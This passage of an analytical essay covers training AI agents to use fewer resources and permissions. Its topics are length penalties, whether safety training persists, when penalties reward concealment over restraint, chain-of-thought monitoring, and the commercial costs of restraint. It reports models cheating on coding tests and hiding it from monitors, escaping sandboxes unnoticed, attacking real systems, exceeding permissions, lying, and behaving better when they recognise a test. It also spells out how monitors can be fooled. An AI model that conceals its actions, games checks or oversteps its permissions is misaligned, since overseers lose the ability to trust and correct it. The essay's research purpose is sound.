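Softening an 8,000-token cutoff with DAPO's penalty on overlong answers did not restore the lost accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, the model scored 28.8 points below the original, compared with 22.3 points below with the plain cutoff. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained models on example answers without reinforcement learning. Training on answers that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens raised accuracy at the highest limit by 4.3 points over the original, while training on longer answers cut off at about that length lowered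 it by 38.4 points. However, the naturally short answers didn't improve accuracy at low limits, so no method in the study gave the cutoff's full benefit without reducing accuracy at high limits.

Lamb and colleagues found that their agents adapted to budgets they had not seen in training, to a different mix of tasks and to a separate environment. These tests measure how well agents follow a budget but provide little evidence about what they would do without one.

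### Whether safety training lasts

Studies of safety training offer less direct evidence on persistence. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. A Qwen model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user instead.

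Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of recorded attempts, first to prefer the safer attempt and then to prefer the more helpful one. The measure of how much safety survived was

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A persistence of 1 means that helpfulness training undid none of the gain in safety, and 0 means that it undid the whole gain. Average persistence was 0.84 at each of two training strengths, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When helpfulness training came first, safety training erased almost all the effect of the helpfulness training, with average persistence of 0.11 and 0.04.

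The same formula would work for the second machine. If control copies take it in 85% of attempts, and further training raises the charged copies' rate from 5% to 21%, persistence is (85 − 21)/(85 − 5) = 0.8.

The 84% figure is probably too optimistic a guide to how well restraint lasts after a charge ends. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The models also learned from fixed recordings, so they never discovered by trying it that a risky action scored well. An agent that continues reinforcement learning when a second machine carries no charge can discover this.

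### Training on reasons

The content of the original training may matter as much as what comes later. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a Claude model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave in very similar scenarios reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%.

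Training directly on such scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved behavior in the original scenarios as much as 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios had, and produced the best overall audit result. The quality of the reasoning mattered, since misbehavior was about 1% when Claude rewrote each answer as a last step to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave, and 19% without that step.

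A charge is more like the examples that showed only the right action, since it rewards an action in one kind of situation without giving a reason. Kutasov and colleagues mostly trained on written examples, although they report similar effects from using the same scenarios in reinforcement learning. They also found that gains from training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that later training rewarded harmless behavior, so it was an easier test than training in which a second machine is free and useful.

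Other evidence on generalization is mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents optimized these methods for several benchmarks at once, while a charge on second machines targets one behavior. The effects of training on ToolPrivBench-style tasks and of DReST partly carried over to new situations, but neither method used a simple charge.

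Charging only for second machines will therefore most likely produce a habit that covers second machines and perhaps similar resources. A team that wants general restraint should charge for many kinds of resource and probably also teach the reasons for restraint. The proposed experiment could test whether teaching the reasons helps by adding a third group of ten copies, trained with the same charge and also on conversations about, for example, whether a user should keep an administrator's password after finishing a job. If the reasons carry over, these copies should leave the free archive alone more often than copies trained with the charge alone.

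## Testing whether the model has learned to conceal

The experiment proposed in the previous section counts how often an agent takes things it doesn't need. If the agent has learned to conceal, that count can fall even though the agent is still taking them. Concealing here means hiding what it takes, which goes beyond just using unmetered resources.

### When hiding scores best

Suppose that taking a resource adds g to the agent's reward. Someone notices with probability d, and the agent then loses P. Hiding the acquisition lowers the probability to d′ but costs h, for instance because it takes extra steps. Compared with leaving the resource alone, which scores 0, the average rewards are

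Open acquisition: g − dP

Hidden acquisition: g − h − d′P

Take g = 1, d = 0.5, d′ = 0.1 and h = 0.2. The best policy depends on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty (P) | Open acquisition | Hidden acquisition | Restraint | What training favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0 | Open acquisition |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | Hidden acquisition |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Hidden acquisition |
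| 10 | −4 | −0.2 | 0 | Restraint |

Hiding scores better than open acquisition once the penalty P exceeds h/(d − d′), which is 0.5 here. It scores better than restraint until P reaches (g − h)/d′, which is 8. A penalty of 5 is therefore enough to stop open acquisition but not hidden acquisition. If d′ is zero, hidden acquisition scores 0.8 whatever the penalty, so no penalty is large enough to stop it.

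Better detection can replace a larger penalty. If P stays at 5, restraint scores best once the chance of noticing hidden acquisition rises from 10% to more than 16%.

Larger penalties also mean that each false alarm lowers the agent's score more. If the detector flags 5% of the attempts in which the agent took nothing, restraint averages −0.05P, and P has to exceed 0.8/(0.1 − 0.05) = 16 before restraint scores best. If the detector flags honest attempts as often as hidden acquisition, no penalty can make restraint score best.

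### Counted and judged penalties

Training can reinforce hiding only if the agent sometimes hides things during training. If it hides an acquisition in one attempt out of 100,000, a run of 50,000 attempts has a 39% chance of including at least one example. But hiding comes in degrees, and the agent may explain an acquisition at length in some attempts and barely mention it in others. If the brief mentions escape the penalty more often, training makes them more common, even if the agent never set out to deceive anyone.

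The penalty also has to depend on whether the request is detected. Suppose a team penalizes the coding agent 0.3 for requesting the second machine, which raises its pass rate from 50% to 75%. The team could detect requests with a counter that records every one, or with a judge (a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and looks for unneeded requests). Suppose the judge catches 90% of the requests that the agent discusses openly and 20% of those it doesn't mention.

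| What the agent does | Average reward, counted charge | Average reward, judged charge |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one machine | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Takes the second machine and discusses it | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Takes the second machine without mentioning it | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The counter gives the agent a reason to use uncounted resources, but no reason to be less frank. The judge may detect acquisition that nobody thought to count, but it also rewards the agent for looking innocent. A counter whose records the agent can edit has the same weakness.

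### Penalizing what a model writes

The clearest evidence that training can teach concealment comes from cheating on coding tasks, not from acquisition. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model to repair small codebases until all the tests passed. They instructed the model not to change the tests, but the software allowed it. A program later undid any changes to the tests, reran them, and counted the attempt as cheating if a test failed. Separately, GPT-4o monitored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

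When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more, but it wrote about this openly and the monitor caught nearly all of it. Baker and colleagues then withheld the reward whenever the monitor flagged cheating. The model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of the remaining cheating.

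The cheating was simple enough for the model to do without reasoning about it, so it was easy to hide. The monitor read only the reasoning, so d′ in the calculation was close to zero. Baker and colleagues note that complex cheating may be harder to hide because the model may have to work out a plan in writing.

Early in training, the penalized model did better than the unpenalized one when the researchers filtered answers through the monitor. But about a quarter of the way through, the share of its accepted answers that cheated began to rise quickly. The researchers could see this only because the program that restored the tests gave them a measure that didn't depend on the monitor.

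A team that penalizes the reasoning also risks losing a good source of evidence. While training a more advanced model without such a penalty, OpenAI found two widespread forms of cheating. A monitor that read the model's reasoning along with its actions caught 95% of instances, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs.

### Penalizing only what a model does

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, found that penalizing only a model's outputs can still make its reasoning less revealing, for two reasons. A model that learns to produce innocent-looking outputs may start to write innocent-looking reasoning as well. And because outputs follow from the reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning makes such outputs more likely, so training reinforces it.

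The experiments used Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In two of the three tasks, a model could reliably succeed only by using an answer it had found or received, and the researchers penalized outputs that mentioned using it. The models kept using the answers, but their reasoning mentioned doing so less often. In the third task, which involved algebra, the penalty changed how the model solved the problem, so there was no concealment.

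The paper proposes two remedies. One uses separate models for the reasoning and the output, and the other stops the output penalty from affecting how training changes the reasoning. Together they restored most or all of the lost information on two of the three tasks without reducing the reward much. On the third, a quiz with hints, the model earned almost no reward with both remedies in place.

Even a counted penalty might lead the agent to conceal its reasons. Reasoning that discusses the second machine often comes just before a request for it, so the penalty makes such discussion rarer. If the agent later takes a machine anyway, it may do so without explaining why. The experiments did not test this.

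### Length penalties and honest reasoning

A length penalty shortens reasoning regardless of its content, which gives an agent an incentive to leave things out. At the earlier made-up rate of 0.00005 per token, an agent avoids a penalty of 0.02 by omitting a 400-token explanation of why it wants a credential. If it loses nothing else by omitting the explanation, h is negative. Studies conflict on whether models trained with length penalties reveal less.

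In several of these studies, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a claim that a professor favors one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning reveals this, and call the reasoning faithful if it does.

Arora and Zanette, who developed one of the length penalties described earlier, found in 2025 that it made reasoning less faithful. The 2026 LessWrong post on the side effects of length penalties tested the same trained models and found that the penalty made reasoning more faithful. Arora and Zanette had searched the reasoning for words such as "professor," while the post used a language model to judge whether the reasoning said that the answer depended on the hint. If a model writes that the professor favors A but that it should think for itself, and then answers A, its reasoning counts as faithful under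 the word search but not under the language model's judgment.

The post's word search closely reproduced the earlier results for all but one model, although the right place for the hint in the question had to be found first. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the measure, not the training.

The post also found an increase in two models its own researchers had trained. For one, shorter answers explained less than half of the increase. But the training had side effects that were not visible in the reasoning. On a coding task, the model often left out code it should have copied, and a judge couldn't tell from the reasoning that it would.

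Little (2026) found in *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* that Qwen models with 4 and 14 billion parameters wrote much shorter reasoning after training with a length penalty. Hints influenced their answers about as much as before, but a monitor could detect that influence less often.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separated two questions. The first was whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If a is the share of correct predictions, their measure of faithfulness is

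(a with the reasoning − a without it) / (1 − a without it)

If the reasoning raises correct predictions from 70% to 79%, it closes 9 of the 30 percentage points left to gain, so faithfulness is 30%. The researchers trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters under three kinds of length pressure. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models answered less consistently. For example, one model had based its diabetes predictions on blood sugar. After training, its reasoning still named blood sugar as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed it.

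Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. They tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a user's opinion or a biased remark had changed the answer. The monitor usually still could, except after very heavy compression.

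| Study | What the researchers measured | Effect of length pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | Whether the reasoning mentions the hint | Fell |
| LessWrong post | Whether the reasoning says the answer depends on the hint | Rose |
| Little | Whether a monitor can detect the hint's influence | Fell |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Whether the reasoning helps predict other answers | Fell in 11 of 15 settings |
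| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Whether a monitor can detect an outside influence | Mostly held up |

A monitor that looks for acquisition needs to find one fact, which a short sentence can reveal, so the monitoring tests are more relevant than the prediction test. But none of these studies rewarded a model for concealing specific information, so they show only how much information brevity removes by accident.

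### Restoring what training removed

Training can also make reasoning more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and the reward for each attempt is

[ln(probability of the output given its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of that output given each attempt's reasoning)] / output length

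Suppose there are two attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2 given the other attempt's reasoning. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the output is equally likely given either attempt's reasoning, the reward is 0.

The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't learn to satisfy a particular one. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning. To discourage the model from inventing a private code, it also penalizes the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs.

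The researchers first trained a 120-billion-parameter model to write less. Its monitorability score, which combines how complete and how readable its reasoning is, from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions. Their method then recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME math problems, which the model had not trained on, the method recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings.

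They also applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it:

| Stage | Attempts that cheated | Cheating the monitor caught | Honest attempts the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the method | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the method | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. With g = 1 and h = 0.2, as in the first example, raising d′ from 0.014 to 0.374 would lower the penalty needed to deter hidden acquisition from about 57 to about 2, ignoring false alarms. But the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. If a team went back to penalizing whatever the monitor caught, the model could learn to hide its cheating again.

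### Newer models can hide more easily

How well a penalty works also depends on how good the model is at hiding. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked this in AISI's tests of new models. They found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any reasoning, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about six minutes. A model that can work out more without writing loses less by keeping a plan out of its written reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

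In another test, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it was following instructions, so the result measures ability, not inclination. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

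### Good behavior in a recognized test

A more direct approach is to train models not to deceive. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, tried this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They taught two OpenAI models to reason about written principles that forbid covert actions, such as lying about their work or secretly breaking a rule. In tests that differed from the training tasks, the o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

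This is a large improvement, but some of it may come from models recognizing the test, so it may be smaller outside tests. The models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common.

Evaluation awareness is now very common in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without believing it or changing its behavior, so the figure does not mean 96% of the results are invalid.

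But it can make a test much less informative. Suppose an agent never hides an acquisition when it suspects a test, but hides one 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of attempts, it will hide an acquisition in only 0.04 × 20% = 0.8% of them. In 200 attempts, there would be only eight in which it didn't suspect a test, and there is a 17% chance that it would hide nothing in all eight.

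After Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during an AISI test, newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often recognize tests.

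Bad behavior is still informative when a model suspects a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a failure even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

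### What a team can check

A falling number of alarms does not show that acquisition has fallen. Suppose a team compares a monitor's alarms with infrastructure logs for 1,000 attempts before and after adding a penalty:

| Situation | Acquisitions in the logs | Acquisitions the monitor flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| After it, if the agent learned restraint | 40 | 36 | 90% |
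| After it, if the agent learned concealment | 200 | 20 | 10% |

Concealment looks better than restraint if the team counts only alarms, with 20 instead of 36. The team can tell the two apart by checking the logs. It should use the same monitor throughout, because OpenAI points out that monitorability results depend on both the agent and the monitor.

The monitor can also flag a smaller share of acquisitions because the agent's reasoning has become shorter. To check for this, the team can ask the monitor to identify a harmless, unpenalized choice, such as which of two equally good software libraries the agent used. If the monitor still identifies 90% of those choices but only 10% of the acquisitions, the agent is omitting acquisitions selectively. The team can also train one copy with a counted charge and another with a judged charge. If the share falls only under the judged charge, the judge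 probably caused the drop.

At least one detector should stay out of training. Developers should neither include it in the reward nor use it to choose which version of the model to keep, since repeatedly choosing the version with the fewest alarms favors versions whose misbehavior it misses. Baker and colleagues warn of a milder form of this problem. If a team fixes only the flaws its monitor finds, training may gradually favor the flaws it misses.

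The held-out detector should also use different evidence from the one used in training. A second language model that reads the same reasoning may miss the same things as the first, whereas the program that restored the tests in OpenAI's experiment did not depend on what the model wrote. For acquisition, the team can use the independent records it already uses to audit the meter. These show what the agent took, but not always whether the task required it.

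Internal probes offer a third kind of evidence. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers inside the model as it works. A team could use the logs to label attempts as with or without acquisition, train a probe on them, and then test it on resources and tasks that were not in its training data. But a probe trained on open acquisition may miss hidden acquisition. Probes are also not fully independent of the written reasoning, since Anwar and colleagues found that making the reasoning more informative also helped probes predict unsafe behavior. If the team adds the probe's score to the reward, the agent can learn to evade the probe as well.

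## What restraint costs and who has reason to pay

Detectors that stay out of training cost a team money, and restrained agents may complete fewer tasks. When competitors avoid these losses, whether a developer keeps accepting them depends on who benefits from the restraint and whether buyers can see it.

| Restraint | Who gains | What it can cost | Can a buyer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using fewer tokens and tool calls | Whoever pays for the computing | Wrong answers on hard tasks | Yes, from the bill |
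| Leaving unneeded permissions alone | Customers, and outsiders whose data or systems are at risk | Unfinished or less thorough work | Only by reading the logs |
| Stopping cleanly | The user who wants the agent to stop | Unfinished work | Yes, by stopping it |
| Failing a task instead of getting around a restriction | The people the restriction protects | A failed task, and perhaps a sale | Seldom, because a workaround looks like success |

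Developers already train agents to be frugal because it lowers their own bills. But when an agent starts a second machine on a customer's cloud account, the developer pays nothing, so saving money does not give developers a reason to curb every kind of acquisition.

### What a saving costs in accuracy

Whether a length penalty hurts a model's accuracy depends partly on what the model can already do. The February 2026 version of *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared penalties of different strengths on two small models learning math. One had not yet learned to reason at length, and stronger penalties consistently lowered its accuracy. The other had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, and it did best with a moderate penalty. The researchers suggest that a model needs to write long, exploratory answers while it is learning to reason.

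Shorter answers also make training faster, but this did not make up for the loss. When every run got 576 hours of processor time, the second model completed more training steps under strong penalties but still did worse.

A later version of the study, which used different models, suggests that the effect of answer length on accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the task. On AIME 2025, the hardest of its four math tests, accuracy rose with length across the whole range for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other. On most other tests, accuracy leveled off or fell when answers became very long. A developer that penalizes length therefore risks losing the most accuracy on hard tasks, which may be the ones customers pay most for.

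Where very long answers lowered accuracy, the model's most common answer to a question was still right at least as often as with shorter answers, but its other attempts included more different wrong answers. If five of ten attempts are correct and the rest give five different wrong answers, a single attempt is right half the time, but the most common answer is correct. Customers who run an agent several times and take the most common answer may therefore want more reasoning than customers who run it once.

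Some results from earlier sections show how much accuracy agents lose by using fewer resources. Dividing the resource saved per question by the drop in the chance of a correct answer gives a break-even value. The saving is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth less than that value.

| Result | Saved per question | Accuracy lost | Break-even value of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 1,200 tokens | About 1 point | 120,000 tokens |
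| Zavidnyi and colleagues, trained with a 4,000-token limit, AIME with a 64,000-token limit | 22,300 tokens | 30.2 points | 74,000 tokens |
| Wang and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, factual questions | 2.24 searches | 0.3 points | 750 searches |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion parameters, factual questions | 0.73 searches | 4.8 points | 15 searches |

If a search costs 1 cent, searching less is worthwhile for the smaller search agent only when a correct answer is worth less than 15 cents. For the larger agent, the threshold is about $7.50, but this is very uncertain because a loss of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

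### Cheaper computing

Falling prices reduce these break-even values. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At a made-up price of $2 per million tokens, the 120,000 tokens in the first row cost 24 cents. After a 13-fold price drop, they would cost about 2 cents, and saving tokens would no longer be worth the lost accuracy on any question worth more than about 2 cents. Token prices alone may fall more slowly, because the cost of reaching a score also falls when models need fewer tokens.

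The decline is also uneven. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of passing fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024. The financial reason to be frugal may therefore last longer on harder problems.

Total spending on computing is still rising. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, its spending is growing fourfold a year, and demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of its Astra model was straining capacity. When capacity is short, wasted tokens can also force a developer to turn customers away.

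An AI developer's reason to limit token use also depends on how customers pay. Surplus tokens cost the developer money under a flat subscription but bring in revenue under a price per token. In *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher 2026), a software developer describes letting GPT-6 Astra run a programming project with its own sub-agents. The project used about 4 billion tokens of a ChatGPT allowance in 35 hours and produced nothing of value. Because the customer was on a subscription, OpenAI had good reason to want the project to use fewer tokens.

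micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), a blog post based on contests between models, found that OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, reasoned much less than their opponents, whereas GPT-6 Astra had reasoned a typical amount. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advertised the new models as "very token-efficient."

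The release got a poor reception, but it isn't clear that frugality was the cause. Mowshowitz mainly complains that Astra misjudges what users want, and also reports that it often does more than they asked. A model can therefore use few tokens and still go beyond the scope of its task.

### Permissions and stopping

No published study appears to have measured how many tasks a commercial agent leaves unfinished after its developer tightens its permissions. The closest evidence comes from the planning framework that Cao and colleagues tried, which made a Qwen model overreach much less often but also cut the share of runs that completed the task without overreaching from 37% to about 21%. A customer who looked only at finished tasks would see a larger drop, from 92.5% of runs to less than 30%.

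That loss may come more from the planning method than from restraint, since Yang and colleagues' training hardly changed models' general abilities, and GPT-5.4 matched DeepSeek V3.2 on SABench while making far fewer unauthorized changes.

Companies have a reason to pay for this kind of restraint when the agent works on their own data, but they first have to notice the problem. If an agent reads a manager's mailbox to improve an email, the customer gets a better email and may never learn how the agent produced it. Companies have even less reason to pay when the agent intrudes on someone else's system, because that system's owner is not the developer's customer.

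Clean stopping is easier to sell, partly because a buyer can find out in a short trial whether an agent stops when told to. It leaves work unfinished, but a user who gives a stop order has normally decided that stopping is worth more than finishing. It has two other drawbacks. An agent may obey a planted order to stop, and it spends time keeping its work in a safe state. If saving a usable copy after every 100 records makes a job 2% longer, every customer waits longer, but only those who interrupt the job benefit.

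Neutrality about running time is harder to sell, because customers will notice the lost work that Thorstad objects to.

### Failing when the only route is forbidden

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks worth $10 each, and a restriction blocks the only workable route in 50 of them. An agent that gets around the restriction earns the company $500 more than one that fails those tasks. But if each workaround has a 1% chance of causing $5,000 in damage, the expected damage from all 50 is $2,500.

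| Who bears the damage | Company's gain from the workarounds | Company's expected loss | Net result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company bears all of it | $500 | $2,500 | −$2,000 |
| Others bear 90% | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

In the first case, the company should prefer the agent that fails, but it may not realize this because there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 workarounds causes damage. Until one does, the agent that breaks the rules looks better. In the second case, the company gains from the workarounds even if it fully understands the risk.

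Training an agent to fail can also cost tasks it could have completed honestly, as the harshest overspending penalty of Lamb and colleagues did.

Persistence is a selling point. Although Astra wasted tokens, Ronacher calls it impressive and "relentless in its pursuit of completion." Benchmarks that check only whether the agent finished also reward persistence, and Abrich showed that some graders overlook unrequested changes.

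There appears to be no documented case of a developer loosening an agent's limits because customers complained that it gave up too easily. Some of the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra were instead that it did too much.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft have done

In September 2026, OpenAI gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model lacked restraint. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that it also used outside tools and services without asking permission.

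Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI acknowledged having to balance this ability against unauthorized behavior.

This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial loss, but the loss may have been modest. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision delayed the next Astra model by weeks. Mowshowitz's complaints about the new model are one reviewer's judgment, but they suggest that OpenAI's tests did not eliminate overreach.

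OpenAI had already accepted other drawbacks of restraint. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the stronger monitoring and security that followed. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

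Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If computing costs keep falling 13-fold a year, the decline will offset this in about 26 days. Cheaper computing weakens the motive for frugality but makes monitoring easier to afford. But a competitor that doesn't monitor gets the same price cuts, so it keeps its relative advantage.

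Microsoft has so far published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the code's overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI, and that it forbids models to try to evade human oversight. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) adds that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail at the task rather than work around the rules.

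That restraint has the most direct cost in sales, and Microsoft has not yet paid it. The company was not using the draft in training when it published the document. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, and it can also change the code later. Its restraint will be tested if one of its agents fails tasks that a competitor's agent completes by getting around a restriction.

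### Which restraints need a rule

Frugality will probably survive competition without a rule, at least where the developer pays for the resource and saving it barely reduces accuracy. Stopping cleanly when interrupted probably will too, because users want it and can test it. Restraint in using a customer's own permissions could survive if customers check what agents do. Restraint toward outsiders and willingness to fail at a forbidden task are the least secure, because the buyer may gain from an agent that lacks them.

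People who think competition can sustain even these restraints can point to OpenAI, which held back a finished model although no law required it to. An agent that damages a customer's systems, or gets news coverage for intruding on someone else's, also loses its developer business. Large customers can write limits into contracts and refuse to buy agents that exceed them.

But OpenAI was responding to more than competition. Beaumont notes that it announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies faced new pressure to answer for misuse of their models. If the prospect of regulation contributed to the delay, the delay is weak evidence that developers need no rules.

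The argument for a rule is that a developer bears the whole cost of a failed task or delayed release, while much of the benefit of restraint goes to people who will never be its customers. A less careful competitor can then take its sales. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI similarly argues that a developer that holds back alone for safety in general can lose ground, and it proposes shared standards. Altman had earlier raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival developers, but Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult.

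A rule could make the company using the agent, or its developer, liable for damage to outsiders. In the example with 50 workarounds, that would shift the other $2,250 of expected damage back to the people who decide which agent to buy or sell. The rule would work only if the injured party could trace the damage to the agent, so it would also require reliable logs.

Another is to require developers to publish how often their agents finish a task without overreaching, alongside how often they finish at all. Of the six models listed earlier from Cao and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ranks first on completion but fifth on completion without overreach, while Ministral-3-14B rises from fourth to first. If both rates were published, buyers could reward restraint they cannot observe themselves, as long as independent testers choose the tasks and models do not behave better just because they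 recognize the test.
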